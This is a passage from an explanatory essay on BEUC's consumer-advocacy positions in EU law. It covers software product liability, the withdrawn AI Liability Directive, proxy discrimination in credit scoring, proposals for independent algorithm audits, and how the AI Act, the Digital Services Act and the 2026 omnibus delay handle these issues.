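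If Article 13 uses "vulnerable" in the same sense, it may not cover the customer with only one open pharmacy. Her judgment is sound, and she pays the high price because she has no alternative. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights network EDRi, argues more broadly in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since financial pressure or exhaustion can change how a person responds to a sales tactic.

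BEUC supported the proposal in a press release on 10 November, the day before publication. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* welcomes, in general terms, rules against unfair personalisation and pricing, and calls on Parliament and the Council to support the proposal's objective. It does not discuss the conditions in Article 13, which fall well short of the ban on profile-based price increases that BEUC had asked for.

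In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations urged lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to spare compliant businesses unnecessary burdens. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council have not taken positions. If they adopt it as it stands, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

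### A lawnmower and the 1985 directive

Under product liability law, a producer must pay for damage that its defective product causes, even if it was not careless. BEUC thought the EU's rules on this, which dated from 1985, suited software badly. For example, a man buys a robot lawnmower whose manufacturer gets the navigation software from another firm. Two years later, the software firm sends out an update that stops the mower from recognising people, and it runs over his foot. The update also destroys the family photos on the phone that controls the mower.

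The 1985 directive covered movable goods. The mower was clearly a product, but it was uncertain whether software sent over the internet was one, so the software firm could argue that it had not produced anything the directive covered. The owner also had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. He could prove the damage by showing his injured foot, but he would need an expert to prove the defect, and probably code and records that only the companies had.

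The manufacturer had two promising defences. It could argue that the defect probably did not exist when it put the mower into circulation, or it could rely on the development-risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. BEUC asked what that "state of knowledge" could mean for a smart product. The problem is worse with a machine that keeps learning after the sale, because the dangerous behaviour may not exist until the machine has learned it.

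### BEUC's demands and the 2024 directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces these rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so someone injured in 2028 by a mower bought before the cut-off date may still have to rely on it.

BEUC's first demand was that software should count as a product. Software, including AI systems, now does, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It also excludes pure information, so an e-book that wrongly lists a poisonous mushroom as edible is still not a product under the directive, although BEUC had asked for "digital content products" to be covered.

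BEUC also wanted everyone in the supply chain whose work had affected a product's safety to be liable for the harm. The lawnmower's owner can now claim the full amount from either the manufacturer or the software firm, if the manufacturer authorised the update. Importers are also liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in some circumstances. The 1985 directive already made producers jointly liable, including those who made components, although BEUC presented joint liability as new. But the directive had no clear rule that a software firm was a producer.

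The new directive compensates people for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally, so it covers the lost photos. It also drops the old 500-euro threshold for property damage. BEUC's request for compensation for the wider consequences of automated decisions was less successful. According to the recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not create liability under the directive by themselves, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan or an inflated price.

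The owner still has to prove his claim, but the directive makes this easier. If he presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the evidence is still too complex for him to prove his case, he may only need to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. BEUC now cites this lighter burden of proof to argue for similar rules on personalised pricing and other unfair practices. A consumer would present signs of a breach, and the business would have to show that it had complied.

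The development-risk defence remains, although member states may exclude it for certain products if they can justify doing so. The relevant period now extends beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. The lawnmower's manufacturer would therefore have to show that nobody could have discovered the fault when the update went out. It also can't argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory, because the directive rules out that defence when the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control.

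BEUC's most radical suggestion was to abandon the concept of "defect" and hold suppliers responsible whenever a safety risk harmed someone who had used the product correctly. The new directive keeps the concept. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account the product's ability to learn after the sale.

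The difference would show in an accident that no existing technology could have prevented. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car, the car brakes as fast as any car could, and a passenger is hurt. The car is probably not defective, so the passenger has no product liability claim. Under BEUC's approach, the suppliers might have to pay, and they could spread the cost across all their customers. That would spare the passenger a dispute about how well the software should have performed. It would also make suppliers insure people against accidents the suppliers could not avoid, which would raise prices and might keep some useful products off the market. BEUC's approach would not end such disputes entirely, because it covers people who used a product "as agreed and expected", and a court would still have to decide what they could expect.

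### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive together with its product liability proposal. The directive was for fault-based claims, which national law governs. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. This could have helped people whose losses product liability does not cover.

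In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, and it withdrew the text later that year. BEUC objected, although it had never been satisfied with the proposal. In 2022 it had complained that consumers would still have to prove a company's fault, which they could hardly do with an opaque system. Without the directive, someone who loses money through a faulty automated decision has to claim under another law, such as the GDPR, or prove fault under their country's ordinary rules.

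## Biased algorithms: independent audits and the AI Act

A scoring model can treat one group of people worse than another while applying the same rules to everyone. Edwards and Veale pointed out that explaining decisions to individuals is a poor way to discover this. In 2018 BEUC also asked for algorithm audits, in which outsiders check whether an automated system obeys the law and treats people fairly. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly leaves this checking to the company that built the system.

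### How an algorithm discriminates

BEUC describes several ways companies can discriminate. A company may give someone the wrong profile because of a statistical error or a biased database. It may use data that aren't relevant enough to the decision, such as a postal address in a credit check. It may also exclude people on purpose. If a profile suggests that a customer belongs to an unwanted group, the software can reject her automatically or never show her the offer. Companies can also use records of ordinary behaviour to infer things that people never disclosed, such as their religion, sexual orientation or gambling addiction. BEUC imagines a company using this kind of information to target a man with personalised products the morning after he loses his job.

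People can have a wrong profile corrected if they find out about it, but an accurate profile can also harm them. In its 2019 paper on AI rights, BEUC gives the example of a system that correctly classifies someone as poor and automatically refuses them a service. BEUC also warns of proxy discrimination, in which a system sorts people by a seemingly neutral trait that is more common in one group than in another.

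Suppose the credit agency from the earlier example lowers the score of anyone who has moved house three times in five years, and the bank refuses all of them. The agency holds no data on ethnicity. Of 1,000 applicants from an ethnic minority, 400 have moved that often, perhaps because landlords give them shorter leases. Of 1,000 other applicants, only 100 have. If the bank also refuses 10% of the remaining applicants in each group, it turns down 460 minority applicants and 190 of the others.

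The woman who scored 540 could be any one of these 650 people. If she asks why, the agency can truthfully tell her that she has moved too often, and it can give a refused applicant from the majority the same reason. Neither applicant can see that the bank refuses 46% of one group and 19% of the other. Asking a few friends about their results would not help much, because a handful of refusals could easily be chance.

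BEUC argued that anti-discrimination law is hard to apply to such cases because it traditionally focuses on protected characteristics, such as skin colour. This is a little too pessimistic, because EU directives of 2000 and 2004 forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in the sale of goods and services. Both cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. The agency's rule might count as indirect discrimination. It would be hard to justify if 6% of frequent movers failed to repay their loans, compared with 5% of other people, but much easier if 25% did. The applicant can't obtain these figures, though, so someone else would have to. BEUC's point is stronger for people whom these directives do not protect, such as those who are simply poor.

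### What the GDPR left out

The GDPR requires companies to be able to prove that they comply with it. A company that causes damage by misusing data must pay compensation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. BEUC asked how a company could prove compliance when its system kept learning by itself, and wanted guidance from the data protection authorities.

The GDPR does not apply if a system uses no personal data, and it can leave bias undetected even when it does apply. In the example, the agency could document that it had collected its data lawfully, kept them accurate and stored them securely. It might still not know that the bank refused 46% of minority applicants, because nobody had calculated the rate. The GDPR does require fair processing, which might cover such an outcome, but the company itself gathers the evidence.

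### The audit proposal

BEUC thought algorithm audits could become as common and as necessary as financial ones. In the example, an auditor could compare refusal rates for the two groups, then submit invented applications that differ only in the number of house moves to see how far the score falls. She could also check whether the repayment records justified the rule. She would need the data and access to the working system, but not the source code, which in a machine-learning system reveals little about whom the system will refuse.

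BEUC wants the auditors to be independent third parties or public bodies. In a footnote, it suggests three arrangements: a public institution could issue certificates, an independent body with a public mandate could examine systems and publish reviews, or a certified employee could check the company's algorithms from inside. An employee would hardly be independent, so the third arrangement meets this demand only if an outside body also checks the employee's work.

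BEUC was unsure which systems to audit. It suggested choosing them by "relevance criteria", such as their importance to society, their legal effects and how much people depend on them. It also wrote that it should always be possible to audit a system to check whether a company was obeying the law. The two ideas are compatible if auditors examine important systems routinely and other systems when they suspect a violation, but BEUC did not say this explicitly.

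BEUC's 2018 paper also left open when audits should take place, saying only that the timing might depend on the system and its purpose. An auditor has no real refusals to count before launch, but a year later hundreds of people may already have been unfairly refused. A system that continues to learn could also pass an audit before launch and fail a later one.

BEUC wanted to reconcile audits with trade secrets. It proposed an "audit trail", a record that would let an auditor trace the stage where a harmful decision arose. Members of the public could ask how a process worked, and the company would have to tell them without revealing its code. After an audit, the authorities could require changes or, as a last resort, prohibit the process for a particular purpose. BEUC writes twice that the measures "could exclude transparency obligations". Taken literally, this would let a company that failed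 its audit disclose less, so BEUC almost certainly meant "include".

BEUC's largest omission is a standard of fairness. An auditor who compares refusal rates would object to a rate of 46% for one group and 19% for another. A second auditor might check whether people with the same score repay equally often, regardless of group, and find nothing wrong. BEUC does not say which test should determine whether an algorithm is fair, or who should pay for the audit.

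BEUC's German member, vzbv, published a more developed proposal in 2019, after commissioning two expert reports. Lawmakers would first decide which systems could do serious harm, using open-ended lists of uses that did and did not need control, and then set stricter rules for riskier systems. Systems in particularly sensitive areas, such as healthcare and self-driving cars, would need approval before going on the market, and authorities could inspect any relevant system at any time afterwards.

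vzbv also had a simpler answer on trade secrets, which was to let inspectors examine everything and oblige them to keep it confidential. Companies would have to log what their systems did and build technical interfaces through which an authority could test them. A central unit of specialists would help the existing regulators, so that a financial supervisor would not need its own machine-learning department. vzbv would also have allowed systems to use only data that were pertinent to the decision, with methods of scientifically proven validity. The credit agency would then have had to justify its rule about moving house before anyone complained.

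### From questions to demands

Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, represented the organisation on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published non-binding ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including non-discrimination and accountability. BEUC called the guidelines a helpful starting point but "not enough" in *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019), a letter to three commissioners that Pachl co-signed.

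By then BEUC had published its list of seven AI rights, covering transparency, accountability, fairness, non-discrimination, safety, access to justice and reliability. The "right to accountability and control" closely resembles vzbv's system of inspections and interfaces. It is an odd right because it consists of duties for companies and powers for authorities, and a refused applicant could do little with it herself.

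In February 2020, members of the European Parliament wanted businesses to have internal review structures and consumers to be able to demand human correction of final decisions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Resolution on automated decision-making processes*. They also wanted algorithms to be explainable to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale. Where important public interests were at stake, they stressed supervision or independent oversight by qualified professionals, which fell short of a general system of outside audits.

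The Commission published a White Paper on AI the same month. It proposed new duties only for high-risk systems, meaning those put to a risky use in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport. A few uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector. BEUC (2020) replied in June that this would leave out financial services and most everyday shopping, and asked why the same biased decision should face different rules in different sectors. It wanted basic duties for every system and stricter ones as the risk rose.

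BEUC's demands on audits had become much firmer in two years:

| Question | June 2018 | October 2019 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Third parties or public bodies, details open | Companies themselves, and authorities with power to inspect | Also independent third parties, compulsory at least for high-risk systems |
| When? | A matter for discussion | Continuously, with prior approval for the highest risks | Before launch and throughout the system's life |
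| With what access? | An audit trail and disclosure without code | Technical interfaces for authorities | Interfaces, plus rights to information and inspection |
| Can authorities ban a system? | As a last resort after an audit | Yes, if the company does not manage a serious risk | Yes, even before its use begins |

BEUC could also cite a survey that its members conducted in nine countries in November and December 2019, which it reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. The panels had just over 1,000 people each in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 each in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. In the first four countries, 51% agreed that AI would lead to unfair discrimination, compared with 37% in the other five. More than half of the respondents in both groups had little trust in authorities to control AI effectively. In the first group, 77% wanted a right to refuse automated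 decisions, compared with 66% in the second.

The gap between the two groups of countries may be partly due to the questionnaire, because only people in the second group could answer "no opinion". Respondents were not hostile to AI in general, and 91% thought it would be useful for predicting traffic accidents. Few had knowingly dealt with an automated decision, and only 18% had experienced the most common kind, a product recommendation. Like the vzbv survey that BEUC had cited earlier, this one is evidence that people were worried, but not that they had been harmed.

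### Who checks under the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, as well as many used in hiring, education and policing. It does not include personalised shopping prices, rankings or ordinary advertising. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

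The provider usually also decides whether it has met these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, seven of the eight areas on the list require only "internal control", without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to certify products). The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, but even there a provider may choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedures for those products, some of which require an outside check.

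The Commission argued in 2021 that AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop, so internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards seemed reasonable. The provider knows its system best, and a shortage of qualified certifiers could delay useful products for months. The Act lets the Commission extend outside checks to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

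BEUC had rejected self-assessment for high-risk systems before the Commission proposed the Act. Its response to the White Paper called for independent third parties to be able to demand design changes before launch. This would help in the example, because an agency that checks itself can pick the measure of fairness on which it does best, and the authorities may not investigate until many people have been refused. An outside check can also fail, particularly if the provider chooses and pays the certifier. The case for self-assessment depends heavily on the "strong enforcement afterwards", and national governments have been slow to set up the authorities meant to provide it.

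These authorities can demand a provider's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code, all of which they must keep confidential, much as vzbv proposed. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documents and ask for a test of the system if the documents are not enough. This is probably the closest the Act comes to BEUC's public audit, although it allows public bodies to investigate without requiring them to.

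Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The refused applicant is unlikely to do so, because she doesn't know about the 46%. A public database of high-risk systems will show her, at most, that the agency's system exists and what it is for. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027.

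The Act also bans some practices without requiring an audit first. One ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It could apply to the newly unemployed man in BEUC's example if the software steered him towards a ruinous loan, but probably not if it only sold him an expensive pair of shoes. Another ban covers systems that infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. This ban does not cover a company that infers the same traits from his purchases, although the GDPR may still apply.

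### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act comes closest to the financial audit that BEUC had in mind. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks of discrimination, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have recently sold the platform other services related to what is being audited. The platform must publish the audit report and explain what it will do about any recommendations.

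For example, an auditor could check whether a large marketplace had properly considered the risk that its ranking system disadvantaged some groups. But the audit covers the platform's compliance with the Digital Services Act, so it need not fully test every algorithm. The platform also chooses the auditor, as companies do for their accounts. Banks and credit agencies are not online platforms, so these audits do not help the refused applicant.

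The AI Act and the Digital Services Act now overlap for AI built into the largest platforms. The Commission supervises such systems under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, and starts by looking at the risk assessments and audits made under the Digital Services Act.

### The 2026 delay

The same regulation postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up supervision. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, had called a delay "urgent" in February because the standards would not be ready. This is a fair objection, since a company that assesses itself needs standards to measure its system against. However,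 the text of the amendment on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page keeps self-assessment for the seven areas, so the delay alone will not bring more outside checks.

To work out that the bank refuses 46% of minority applicants, someone needs to know or estimate their ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use such data to look for bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use these systems and to those that build or use other AI.

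In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (February 2026), BEUC asked lawmakers to keep such exceptions narrow. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (May 2026), it complained of "uncontrolled processing of previously protected personal data". If this refers to the bias checks, "uncontrolled" is an exaggeration. A company may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, will not do. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access to them. The ban on access protects applicants' privacy, but it could make an independent audit harder if an outside auditor counts as another party.

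In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), its response to the final adoption on 29 June, BEUC welcomes a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and notes that credit scoring and life and health insurance remain on the high-risk list. But it objects that the law now excludes machinery from the Act's stricter safety requirements, and that consumers may deal with high-risk systems for "several more years" without the promised protection.

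The actual delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and one year for AI in products, but BEUC's estimate could prove too low for some systems. The high-risk rules generally apply to a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The amendment clarifies the scope of this grace period, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If the credit agency puts its model on the market in November 2027 and never changes the design significantly, it may never have to carry out the Act's checks for bias.
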